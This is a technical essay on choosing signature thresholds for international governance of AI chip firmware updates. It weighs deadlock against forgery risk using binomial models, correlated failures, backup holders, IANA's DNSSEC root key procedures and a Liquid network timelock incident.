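| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
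| 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 15 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 15 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The rows for three holders show a problem for chip governance, because Aarne and Petrie mention three major states or blocs as a possible set of approvers. With three holders, no threshold can tolerate even one unreliable member. If k = 2, one bloc can sign a different update with each of the others, and if k = 3, it can block every update. Adding a fourth independent holder and keeping k = 3 would solve this, but the three blocs would have to agree on who it should be.

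Going from seven holders to nine doesn't raise the largest f, which would take ten holders, but it does give the designer a choice of thresholds. With nine holders and f = 2, a threshold of 6 tolerates one more absent holder than a threshold of 7, but one fewer captured holder.

### When no threshold fits

Suppose that three of seven holders belong to one alliance, and a war could stop all three from signing. The designer also fears that two holders might each sign two conflicting updates. The system can survive three absences only if k is at most 4, and it can resist two double signers only if k is at least 5, so no value of k meets both requirements.

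The designer could add two holders, which would be enough to reach the 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 that the formula requires, and raise k to 6. But the new holders have to be independent of the existing seven. If both join the same alliance, a war could make five holders unavailable at once, and surviving that would take at least 13 holders in total. If one of the new holders might also sign conflicting updates, f rises too.

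The threshold has to rise with the number of holders. Shamir points out that extra pieces are easy to issue while k stays the same, which is convenient for a company whose executives come and go. Doing this for chip updates can be dangerous. Adding two holders to a 5-of-7 scheme would make it a 5-of-9 scheme that survives four absences instead of two, but the smallest overlap between two signing groups would fall from three holders to one. Backup holders who can sign also count toward n, so adding them has the same effect.

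If the states can't find suitable newcomers, they have to give up one of the requirements. They could keep k at 5 and accept that the alliance's absence would halt updates, which is easier to tolerate if chips can continue under their old firmware or a baseline ruleset. Or they could lower k to 4 and find another defence against conflicting updates, such as the signing devices Aarne and Petrie propose, which record past signatures and block contradictory ones. If those devices worked perfectly, no holder could sign two conflicting updates, and a 4-of-7 scheme would survive the three absences. If an attacker bypassed the block on even one device, its holder could again help to approve two contradictory updates.

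## Choosing the threshold by expected loss

A seven-holder scheme that must withstand two captured holders and two missing ones can use a threshold of 3, 4 or 5. To choose among them, a designer can estimate the probabilities of deadlock (too few signatures) and forgery at each threshold k, and how large a loss a deadlock or forgery would cause.

The expected cost of a threshold is

(chance of deadlock × cost of deadlock) + (chance of forgery × cost of forgery).

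Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice. If a forgery costs R times as much as a deadlock, the best k is the one that minimises

chance of deadlock + R × chance of forgery.

R is lower if the chips lock down when their firmware expires than if they keep running, because a lockdown increases the loss from a deadlock. R can also differ between a security patch and a new table of signers. Petrie and Aarne allow a separate threshold for each kind of update, so a designer can repeat the calculation for each.

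Engineers often describe a system by the number of failures it tolerates, but this number can hide large differences in risk. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of servers that vote to keep a shared record. Four servers with a quorum of three tolerate one faulty server, and so do five servers with a quorum of four. But if each server has a 1% chance of failing, the larger group is 42 to 60 times less likely to end up with conflicting records and only 1.67 times more likely to stall.

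### Seven independent holders

Suppose that each of seven holders has a 10% chance of losing its share, and a 5% chance of having it captured, before the group next replaces missing holders. These figures are illustrative. Real ones would have to come from yearly estimates for each state. A yearly loss rate of 1%, for example, gives about a 9.6% chance of loss over ten years. Suppose also that the holders fail independently, and that an adversary who captures a share only copies it, so the holder can still sign for the legitimate side.

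If each holder has a chance p of losing its share, the chance that exactly j of the n holders do so is

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. A deadlock takes at least n − k + 1 losses, so its probability is the sum of this formula from j = n − k + 1 up to n. With k = 5, that means three or more losses:

- exactly three: 35 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁴ = 2.30%
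- exactly four: 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ = 0.26%
- five or more: 0.02%

The total before rounding is 2.57%. To calculate the chance of forgery, the designer replaces p with q, the chance that a given holder is captured, and adds up the terms from j = k to n. With k = 5, the term for exactly five captures is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95², or about 0.0006%, and the terms for six and seven are too small to change the rounded figure.

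The table gives the results for the other thresholds. The last three columns show expected loss as a fraction or multiple of the loss from one deadlock, so 0.02 means 2% of that loss.

| k | Chance of deadlock | Chance of forgery | Expected cost, R = 1 | Expected cost, R = 100 | Expected cost, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018% | 0.38% | 0.0039 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.019% | **0.0029** | **0.022** | 0.20 |
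| 5 | 2.6% | 0.0006% | 0.026 | 0.026 | **0.032** |
| 6 | 15% | 0.00001% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 52% | under 0.0000001% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A threshold of 4 is best if a forgery is as bad as a deadlock or 100 times as bad, and 5 is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. Requiring every key holder to sign, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, makes a deadlock more likely than not at these rates.

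### The cost ratio at which k changes

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 adds one way to fail and removes another. The scheme now deadlocks if exactly n − k holders are lost, but an adversary with exactly k captured shares can no longer forge an update. The higher threshold is therefore worthwhile when

R > (chance that exactly n − k are lost) ÷ (chance that exactly k are captured).

For the step from 4 to 5, this is 2.30% ÷ 0.0188%, or about 122. The step from 3 to 4 lowers expected loss once R passes 0.72, the step from 5 to 6 at about 20,900, and the step to unanimity only at about 3.6 million. Each step's ratio is 171 times the previous step's, because (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 171. A designer therefore needs only a rough estimate of R, unless R is near one of these ratios.

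Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, worked out the best k directly. The paper deals with systems such as relay circuits, whose parts can fail to close when they should or fail to open when they should, and it points out that a committee judging good and bad projects has the same structure. For key holders, the formula becomes

K = [ln R + n × ln((1 − q) ÷ p)] ÷ ln[(1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (pq)],

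and the best threshold is K rounded up to a whole number. (If K is already whole, K and K + 1 are equally good.) With the illustrative rates, K is 3.96 when R is 100 and 4.41 when R is 1,000, which gives thresholds of 4 and 5 as before.

At R = 100, the expected loss with a threshold of 5 is only 0.004 deadlocks higher than with a threshold of 4. The calculation leaves out the danger that holders sign two conflicting updates, and 5 of 7 protects against this much better. A designer who worries about even one or two double signers therefore has good reason to accept the slightly higher expected loss.

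### Captured holders who stop signing

Captured holders may refuse to sign for the legitimate side, as a coup government might, and their shares then add to the risk of deadlock as well as forgery. If loss and capture never happen to the same holder, each holder has a 15% chance of being unavailable to the legitimate side. At k = 5, deadlock occurs when at least three of the seven holders are unavailable. The chance of that is about 7.4%, nearly triple the earlier figure. At k = 4, the risk of deadlock rises from 0.27% to 1.2%. The risk of forgery doesn't change, since the adversary has the same shares as before.

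This makes a high threshold less attractive. A threshold of 5 is now better than 4 only if R exceeds about 329, instead of 122. If the two failures are equally bad, a threshold of 3 has the lowest expected loss. But the designer should rule out any threshold of half the holders or fewer before comparing expected losses, because it allows conflicting updates.

A designer can add refusals in the same way, with a separate probability for each kind of update. But refusals are rarely independent, because states that object to a rule often share a reason.

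### Holders who fail together

Suppose three of the seven holders belong to one alliance, and there is a 5% chance that a war makes all three lose their shares at once. Otherwise the original 10% loss rate applies to everyone, and captured holders still sign.

With k = 5, losing the three allies is enough for a deadlock. The total risk is

0.95 × 2.57% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.4%.

With k = 4, the war causes a deadlock only if at least one of the other four holders has also lost its share, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. The total is

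0.95 × 0.27% + 0.05 × 34.4% = 2.0%.

The war raises the average loss rate across the seven holders only from 10% to 11.9%. If all seven had an independent 11.9% chance of loss, the risk of deadlock would be 4.1% at k = 5 and 0.53% at k = 4. The true risk is nearly twice as high at k = 5 and nearly four times as high at k = 4, because the war makes losses happen together, which the average doesn't account for.

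Averaging matters much less when holders differ only in reliability. If two holders had a 30% chance of loss and the other five had 2%, the average would still be 10%, but the risk of deadlock at k = 5 would be about 1.0%, lower than if all seven had a 10% chance. A designer can calculate this risk by listing all 128 combinations of lost and surviving holders, multiplying the holders' probabilities to get the probability of each combination, and adding up the probabilities of the combinations that block signing.

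Data centres provide some of the best evidence on joint failures. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a 2010 study by Ford, Labelle and colleagues at Google, covers a year of operation in dozens of storage clusters. About 37% of server failures came in bursts of two or more, with each failure starting within two minutes of the last. Most large bursts involved servers that shared a rack or group of racks. In the study's models, this correlation cut the average time before data became unavailable by a factor of at least 100.

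One of those models resembles a 6-of-9 key scheme, since it divides data into nine pieces, any six of which can recover it. When servers failed independently, repairing them 10% faster reduced the time data was unavailable by 19%. When the model included correlated failures, even 90% faster repair reduced it by only 6%. States won't fail at the same rates as servers, but the mechanism is the same. Replacing holders quickly helps if they disappear one by one, but may come too late if enough of them disappear on the same day.

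Joint capture pushes the threshold in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that an adversary has a 1% chance of copying the shares of all three allies, perhaps through a flaw in a signing device they all bought. The risk of forgery at k = 4 rises about tenfold, to 0.20%, because the adversary then needs only one more share. At k = 5 it rises about 24-fold, to 0.015%.

| Assumption | Deadlock at k = 4 | Deadlock at k = 5 | R at which 5 replaces 4 | R at which 6 replaces 5 |
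|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders | 0.27% | 2.6% | 122 | 20,900 |
| Captured holders also refuse | 1.2% | 7.4% | 329 | 35,400 |
| 5% chance that three are lost together | 2.0% | 7.4% | 291 | 19,900 |
| 1% chance that three are captured together | 0.27% | 2.6% | 12 | 878 |
| Both joint events possible | 2.0% | 7.4% | 29 | 834 |

If a forgery does 1,000 times as much harm as a deadlock, a 1% chance of joint capture is enough to raise the best threshold from 5 to 6. The designer then accepts at least a 15% risk of deadlock to guard against a capture that will probably never happen. Removing the shared device would be better, because it would lower the risk of forgery without making deadlock more likely.

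### A formula for the best fraction

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, offer a shorter calculation for somebody protecting their own bitcoin. They describe a scheme only by the fraction of keys it requires, τ = k/n, and assume that

- the owner's chance of having enough keys is 1 − aτ²/2, and
- the attacker's chance of having enough keys is 1 − bτ²/2.

With a threshold of zero, anybody could move the money, so both chances are 1. The numbers a and b determine how fast the two chances fall as the threshold rises. Ray and Saraswathi also consider thresholds that change with time, but here the threshold stays fixed.

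If the bitcoin is worth V, the owner loses V whenever they don't have enough keys, whether or not the attacker does. If both have enough, Ray and Saraswathi assume that each is equally likely to move the money first, so the owner loses V/2 on average. The expected loss is therefore

V × [1 − owner's chance + ½ × owner's chance × attacker's chance].

Putting in the two formulas and setting the slope to zero gives abτ² = b − a, so the best fraction is

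τ* = √((b − a) ÷ (ab)).

This works only if b is larger than a, meaning that a higher threshold hurts the attacker more than the owner. In Ray and Saraswathi's example, a = 1 and b = 2.5, so τ* is √0.6, or about 0.77. With seven keys, that is a threshold of 5.4. The expected loss is 39.0% of V for 5 of 7 and 39.3% for 6 of 7, so 5 is slightly better.

Losses that large show that the example isn't meant to be realistic. Even at the best threshold, the owner has a 30% chance of being locked out and the attacker has a 25% chance of having enough keys. The formula for the attacker's probability also goes negative once τ exceeds about 0.89, so with these numbers it can't describe a rule that requires every key.

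### Whether better security raises or lowers the threshold

According to the formula, τ* rises when b does. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of an owner who moves keys from an unlocked drawer to a safe. In the model, the safe increases b, so each rise in the threshold now reduces the attacker's chance by more. The owner gets more protection for the same added risk of lockout and should therefore choose a higher threshold, although the safe might seem to allow a lower one. Engraving the keys on fireproof metal lowers a, which also raises the best threshold because each additional required key reduces the owner's access by less.

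In the seven-holder calculation, better storage favors a higher threshold, while better guards favor a lower one. If better storage cuts each holder's chance of loss from 10% to 5%, a threshold of 5 becomes better than 4 once R passes 19, instead of 122. If better guards instead cut each holder's chance of capture from 5% to 1%, with the chance of loss still at 10%, R must pass about 67,600 before 5 is better. Forgery is then so unlikely at k = 4 that requiring a fifth signature is rarely worth the added risk of deadlock. At R = 1,000, for example, better guards lower the best threshold from 5 to 4.

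The models disagree because they represent security differently. In Ray and Saraswathi's model, security determines how much the threshold affects the attacker's chance of success. In the other, it determines how likely each share is to be captured, and the threshold's effect follows from how many shares the attacker needs. The second model fits guards and secure devices better, because they protect individual shares. Better security alone is not a reason for states to raise k.

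Ray and Saraswathi also treat 2 of 3 and 4 of 6 as the same scheme, since both require two-thirds of the keys. They acknowledge that the two may differ in practice and leave the matter to future research. With a 10% chance of loss and a 5% chance of capture, the difference is large:

| Rule | Chance of deadlock | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.6% | 0.009% |

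The larger scheme has a lower risk of both failures, and its risk of forgery is about 84 times lower. A threshold given only as a fraction of the holders doesn't show this, so it is of little help to states deciding how many holders to have.

The model also assumes that the owner's chance of having enough keys is independent of the attacker's. A single theft breaks that assumption because it takes a key from the owner and gives it to the attacker. The model also leaves out shared causes such as a war, so a designer would have to guess how they change the two curves.

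Finally, the formula doesn't include R. If a designer keeps the same two curves but sums separate losses for deadlock and forgery, the total either rises or falls all the way from τ = 0 to τ = 1, so the best threshold is always one of the extremes. The formula gives an intermediate answer only because it adds no loss for an attacker's success when the owner is already locked out. Forged firmware could do great harm even after the legitimate holders had lost the ability to sign, so the formula isn't suitable for setting a chip threshold.

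### Searching every combination of keys

A rule can treat keys differently, for example by requiring key 1 together with either key 2 or key 3. Eyal searched for the best rule of any kind, given each key's probabilities of being safe, lost, leaked or stolen.

For each rule, the search goes through all 4ⁿ combinations of key states for n keys. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual states to get the probability of each combination, then adds up the probabilities of those in which the owner can sign and the adversary can't. There are 18 rules for three keys, 7,579 for five and about 2.4 trillion for seven. Eyal checked every rule for up to five keys. For six and seven, an evolutionary search started with random rules, kept the better ones, made small random changes to them, and stopped when the results no longer improved.

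With three identical keys, the common 2-of-3 rule is best when fault rates are small and loss is about as likely as leakage. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being leaked, the 2-of-3 rule fails 1.45% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key. Letting any one key sign is better when loss is much more likely than leakage, and requiring all three is better when leakage is much more likely. Eyal counts both failures as equally bad, so these results correspond to R = 1.

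Eyal also found that adding a key to an odd number of keys may not help. Suppose theft is the only risk, and each key has a 10% chance of being stolen. A 2-of-3 rule fails when at least two keys are stolen, which happens 2.8% of the time. With four keys, two thefts are still enough to let the thief sign under a 2-of-4 rule or to stop the owner from signing under a 3-of-4 rule. Both rules fail 5.2% of the time because there are more keys to steal, so the owner would do better to ignore the fourth key. A fifth key does help, because a 3-of-5 rule survives two thefts and fails only 0.86% of the time.

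This preference for odd numbers depends on treating forgery and deadlock as equally bad. A thief needs three keys to forge a signature under 3 of 4 but only two under 2 of 3, so if forgery is much worse than deadlock, the fourth key is worth having. States with an even number of holders needn't add or drop one just to make the number odd.

For four identical keys with a small risk of theft and similar, low risks of loss and leakage, the best rule Eyal's search found treats the keys unequally. One special key can sign with any other, or the three ordinary keys can sign together. If loss, leakage and theft each have a 1% chance, this rule fails 0.21% of the time, compared with 0.24% for both 2 of 4 and 3 of 4.

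However, multiplying out the probabilities shows that the unequal rule fails exactly as often as a 2-of-3 rule that ignores the fourth key. This is true for any fault rates, as long as all four keys have the same rates and fail independently. The unequal rule therefore avoids the harm that a fourth key does under the two ordinary rules, but gains nothing from having the key.

Unequal rules help when the keys differ. In one of Eyal's examples, two keys each have a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leakage. The third has a 10% chance of leakage but can't be lost, so the owner can safely make it compulsory. The best rule requires the third key plus either of the others, and it fails 1.22% of the time. The best k-of-n rule is 2 of 3, which fails 1.45% of the time.

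In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) extended the search to as many as twelve keys by starting with the likeliest combinations of key states and skipping rules that could add almost nothing. In one seven-key example, the 50 likeliest of 16,384 combinations accounted for over 91% of the probability. For some mixed sets of six or eight keys, they found rules that treat keys unequally and were better than any k-of-n rule they tried.

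If the key holders were states, the compulsory key in the example would give a veto to a state that is unlikely to lose its share, even if that share is more likely than the others to leak. Other governments would probably resist this, and the gain in the example is only about a quarter of a percentage point. That gain would disappear if the estimates were slightly wrong about which state is dependable. An equal rule is easier to defend unless the differences between holders are large and well documented.

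### When the rates are guesses

Mouallem and Eyal found no public statistics on how often keys are lost or leaked, and estimates for states are no better. Knowing how far the guesses can move before the best k changes is therefore more useful than knowing the best k for a single set of guesses. The table shows the cost ratio at which the best k changes from 4 to 5 if the designer halves or doubles each of the illustrative rates, with all seven holders independent.

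| Chance of loss | Capture 2.5% | Capture 5% | Capture 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 281 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1,812 | 122 | 9 |
| 20% | 9,051 | 612 | 45 |

Halving or doubling the chance of capture moves the point where the best threshold switches from 4 to 5 by a factor of about 14, compared with a factor of five or six for the chance of loss. Capture has the larger effect because the switch depends on four holders being captured but only three being lost. A designer's limited time for improving the estimates is therefore best spent on the risk of capture.

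At R = 1,000, a threshold of 5 is best in five of the nine cells, 4 in two and 6 in two. It is often easier to start with a threshold and work out the range of estimates for which it is best. If R is 1,000 and the chance of loss is 10%, a threshold of 5 is best when the chance of capture is between about 2.9% and 9.4%. Reviewers may be able to agree that the true chance lies in that range even if they can't agree on a number.

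R is also a guess, and probably a worse one, since nobody has experienced either failure in a chip scheme. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suggest a test that needs only a plausible range for R. For each k, the designer draws a line showing how expected loss rises with R. The lowest line at each R gives the best threshold, which changes where a different line becomes the lowest. Li and Hai prove that the best k never falls as R rises, even if failures are correlated, so a designer who finds the same k at both ends of the range can use it throughout.

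Li and Hai also tested how much the threshold matters, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer code. Compared with majority voting, choosing k by expected loss and allowing for correlated errors reduced the average loss by 15.7%. About four-fifths of that improvement came from taking the losses into account and the rest from modelling the correlation, although allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. AI models' mistakes are a poor guide to how often states lose keys, and a scheme with one dominant alliance could easily reverse those proportions. Still, the result is a reason to settle on a range for R before building an elaborate model of correlation.

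If the best threshold changes within the plausible range for R, the designer can compare how much expected loss each threshold would add, relative to the best choice, if R were at the other end of the range. With the original rates and independent holders, a threshold of 5 adds at most 0.023 deadlocks for any R from 1 to 20,900. A threshold of 4 adds 0.16 deadlocks when R is 1,000 and about 1.9 when R is 10,000. A designer who can't say whether a forgery would be ten times or ten thousand times as bad as a deadlock should therefore choose 5.

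The same comparison should include at least one joint loss and one joint capture, because a small chance of either can matter more than doubling an individual rate. Suppose a 1% chance of joint capture changes the best threshold, and nobody knows whether the true chance is 0.1% or 3%. The designer then learns more by finding out which holders share equipment, suppliers or protectors than by refining the rates for each state.

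## Adding recovery shares and dormant backup holders

States can make a deadlock less likely without lowering k by arranging backups, so that signing continues or can restart after several holders have lost their shares. But anyone who can restore signing can usually also forge an update, either directly or by installing their own signers. A designer therefore has to check who could use each backup to sign, and under what conditions.

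People use "backup" for four arrangements. A holder can keep a spare copy of its own share. The states can add holders without changing the signing threshold, k. They can give recovery shares, which play no part in routine signing, to a separate group with its own threshold. Or they can appoint dormant holders, whose signatures the chips accept only after a delay, such as 60 days without a valid update.

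| Arrangement | Who can now forge an update | Who can now restore signing |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copy of a share | Any k holders, as before, but a thief can take the share from either of two places | The holder that lost the original, without anyone's help |
| Extra holders under the same k | Any k of the larger group | Any k of the larger group, who can carry on after more losses than before |
| Separate recovery group | Any k holders, and also the recovery group if it has everything it needs to rebuild the key | The recovery group, together with whoever keeps the encrypted backup |
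| Dormant holders | Any k holders at any time, and enough dormant holders once the delay has passed | Enough dormant holders, but only after the delay |

### Copying shares and adding holders

If each of seven holders keeps a second copy of its share in another vault, and each copy independently faces the illustrative risks of 10% loss and 5% capture, a holder has only a 1% chance of losing both copies. But a thief can capture either copy, so the chance of capture rises to 9.75%. In a 5-of-7 scheme, the second copies cut the risk of deadlock from 2.6% to 0.003% but raise the risk of forgery 26-fold, to 0.016%. Raising the threshold to six returns the risk of forgery to its original 0.0006%, with a 0.2% risk of deadlock.

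Those figures overstate the benefit of spare copies, because a second copy does not protect against coups or refusals. At k = 6, two refusals are enough to stop all updates. The copy also has to exist and be readable, and StakeHound and Prime Trust each discovered too late that they had no usable copy.

Extra holders also protect against coups and refusals if they are independent of the original seven. Adding two holders with the same loss and capture rates turns a 5-of-7 scheme into a 5-of-9 scheme. Deadlock then takes five losses instead of three, and its probability falls from 2.6% to 0.09%. But an adversary who needs five shares can now choose from 126 groups of five instead of 21, and the risk of forgery rises from about 0.0006% to 0.0033%. The smallest overlap between two quorums also falls from three holders to one, which makes conflicting updates easier to pass. These risks remain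 even if the two new holders promise to sign only in emergencies, because the chips will accept their signatures at any time.

Raising k to 6 fixes this. A 6-of-9 scheme has the same overlap as a 5-of-7 scheme and lower risks of forgery and deadlock, so it is better however the designer weighs the two.

| Scheme | Chance of deadlock | Chance of forgery | Smallest overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
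| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 5 of 7 with spare copies | 0.003% | 0.016% | 3 |
| 6 of 7 with spare copies | 0.20% | 0.0006% | 5 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.0033% | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.83% | 0.0001% | 3 |

The two new holders can be less dependable than the original ones. If each had a 30% chance of losing its share, three times the rate for the others, the risk of deadlock at 6 of 9 would be about 2.6%, the same as for 5 of 7 without them. If each had a 15% chance of capture, again three times the rate for the others, the risk of forgery would also be about the same as for 5 of 7. States that can't find two equally dependable holders may therefore still gain from adding less dependable ones, as long as they raise k and the new holders don't fail at the same time as the others.

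### Keys that are easy to lose but hard to steal

Mouallem and Eyal found a stronger effect for cryptocurrency wallets. In their example, an owner has two ordinary keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking. A wallet that requires both keys fails 2% of the time. The owner then adds weak keys, such as a difficult password memorised but never written down. Each has a 30% chance of loss but can't leak. The best rule accepts any one weak key, or both ordinary keys together.

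According to Mouallem and Eyal, two weak keys cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.6%. Multiplying the probabilities for their rule gives 0.6% with only one weak key and about 0.2% with two, so the benefit may be larger than they state.

The result assumes that the designer knows every probability, that the keys fail independently, that a lockout is exactly as bad as a theft and, most importantly, that the weak keys never leak. If each weak key had even a 1% chance of leaking, the same rule with two weak keys would fail about 2.2% of the time, slightly more often than with none. No share held by a government has a zero chance of capture, and no state would let a single backup holder rewrite the rules for every chip. Even so, a backup holder that is hard to reach, or quite likely to lose its share, can still be useful if an adversary would find it very hard to capture.

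### How IANA protects the internet's root key

The best-documented recovery group protects a key that much of the internet relies on. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets software check the answers by following a chain of signatures up to a single key for the root, the top level of the system. IANA, the organisation that manages the root, uses this key about four times a year to sign a set of other keys. One belongs to the company Verisign, which uses it to sign the root's contents day to day.

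Under its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), IANA keeps the root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. The devices are at two sites, which IANA uses equally. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, and activating a device takes three of them. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community with no ties to IANA's parent body or Verisign.

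An officer doesn't carry a piece of the signing key, or even the card that activates the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) explains how the various keys, cards and safes fit together:

| Role | What the person has | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer (7 per site, 3 needed) | A metal key | With the administrator's key, a deposit box containing that officer's activation cards |
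| Ceremony administrator | A second metal key | Nothing alone, but no officer's box opens without it |
| Safe controller (2 per safe) | A combination | Either the safe with the signing devices or the safe with the deposit boxes, never both |
| Recovery key share holder (7 in total, 5 needed) | A smart card, usually in a bank | One share of the key that decrypts the backups |

The cards have a PIN, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for all of them and publishes it. The security comes from the boxes, the safes and the number of people who have to be in the room.

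IANA designed these combinations so that, if 5% of the people involved are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million. The officers provide little of this protection. At a 5% rate, the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is 0.38%. A colluding group would also need an administrator, a staff witness and a controller for each of the two safes. With two people in each of these four roles, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75% per role, and 0.38% × 0.0975⁴ is about one in three million. This calculation assumes that people become dishonest independently. A government that could give orders to IANA might compel people in all four staff roles at once.

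The recovery group is there in case the signing devices at both sites fail. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at each site, in the same safe as the devices. Five of the seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that decrypts them. IANA's newer devices use a different backup key, with the same 5-of-7 rule. The recovery holders can't sign alone, because they don't have the backup and can't enter the buildings without an escort. A thief who stole the backup couldn't decrypt it without the rebuilt key. Under the 2022 procedure, rebuilding the key requires five recovery holders, three crypto officers and six staff.

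Losing recovery shares doesn't stop routine signing either. If three recovery holders lost their cards, the remaining four couldn't rebuild the backup key, but the working devices would still contain it, and IANA could issue new cards. In a 5-of-7 chip scheme that divides the signing key itself, losing three shares would leave no working copy of the key.

IANA also signs ahead, with each ceremony producing a whole quarter's signatures at least 33 days before the quarter begins. If the participants discover at a ceremony that the key is gone, the existing signatures last at least another 33 days. IANA plans to create a replacement key within 48 hours and then give the internet's operators at least 30 days to install it, which leaves about one day to spare in the worst case.

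### What rival states would lack

Adopting IANA's thresholds would not make another key scheme as safe as IANA's, because most of IANA's plans rely on IANA itself as the last resort. If the officers can't travel, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes while cameras record them. If both sites are unavailable, staff can generate a temporary key on a new device elsewhere and publish it. IANA can therefore get around its 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 rules in an emergency, and people accept this because they trust it to do so openly.

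Rival states would have no such organisation. A drill in the hands of one state's officials would look like an attack to the others. Each of the two sites would also need a host country, which could seize the building along with the signing devices, the encrypted backups and the officers' cards. For a treaty among rivals, keeping each state's share at home would be safer, although the states would lose the single guarded room where they can all watch one another.

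Publishing a replacement key wouldn't work for chips either. DNS server operators install a new root key on IANA's word because they want correct answers, but the owner of an AI chip may want to escape its rules. An owner who could add a public key by hand could add their own and lift every limit. The chip must therefore require a signature from a key it already stores, so the states must choose their recovery keys before the first chip leaves the factory, or while a quorum can still sign.

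The volunteers have less reason to quarrel than states would. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists recovery holders from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States. No contract obliges them to turn up. They all want the DNS to keep working and none gains if it stops, whereas some states might gain from a deadlock.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008, divides the internet's root key among several separate operators, some or all of whom would have to combine their fragments. This is closer to a treaty scheme than the arrangement the internet adopted, in which the root key has a single operator. The root key therefore offers no evidence on whether several organisations could run such a scheme together for years.

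### Liquid's emergency keys

The Liquid network uses dormant holders. Moving any of its bitcoin reserve normally takes 11 of 15 signatures. If coins stay unmoved until a timelock expires (14 days in 2020), any two of three emergency keys can move them too. The regular signers are supposed to refresh each timelock before it expires, so the emergency keys should work only if at least five of the fifteen signers are missing.

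In June 2020 the emergency keys became usable while the regular signers were working normally. Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, explained that a bug sometimes caused the network to refresh timelocks shortly after they expired instead of before. This had usually affected small sums, but Liquid's reserve had grown from 100 bitcoin in December 2019 to more than 2,000, and one timelock covered 870 of them. Blockstream said that this timelock was expired for 40 minutes, while James Prestwich, the developer who noticed the problem, told CoinDesk that the emergency keys could have accessed the funds for about an hour.

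Nobody took the money, and Blockstream said that nobody had ever accessed the emergency keys. The network refreshed the timelock without human help, but a complete fix took longer because somebody had to install new firmware by hand on the signers' security devices. AI chips with a faulty delay might have the same problem on a much larger scale, and their owners might not want the fix.

The bug briefly reduced the number of keys a thief needed from eleven to two. An attacker with two emergency keys could deliberately achieve the same thing by keeping five regular signers from signing for 14 days, perhaps by attacking their networks or having them arrested. After the incident, Blockstream's chief executive said the company was working to shorten the delay to seven days, according to CriptoNoticias. That would get the money back sooner after a real disaster, but would also halve the time an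 attacker must keep the signers offline.

### Dormant holders for chips

Suppose a 5-of-7 chip scheme adds five dormant holders, any three of whom can sign after 60 days of silence. If the dormant holders have the same 10% loss rate and 5% capture rate, and all holders fail independently, a permanent deadlock occurs only when at least three of the seven regular holders and at least three of the five dormant ones lose their shares. The probability of this is 2.57% × 0.86%, or about 0.02%. Forgery through the dormant group requires a deadlock among the regular holders and the capture of at least three dormant holders. This adds a risk of 2.57% × 0.12%, or 0.003%, and brings the total risk of forgery to about 0.0036%, close to the figure for 5 of 9.

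However, the calculation assumes that the deadlock happens by chance. If the adversary can silence three regular holders at will, the 2.57% factor no longer applies, and the risk of forgery rises to about 0.12%, roughly 190 times what it was without the dormant group. Three regular holders could create the same risk by refusing to sign. They can't pass an update alone, but they may have allies in the dormant group.

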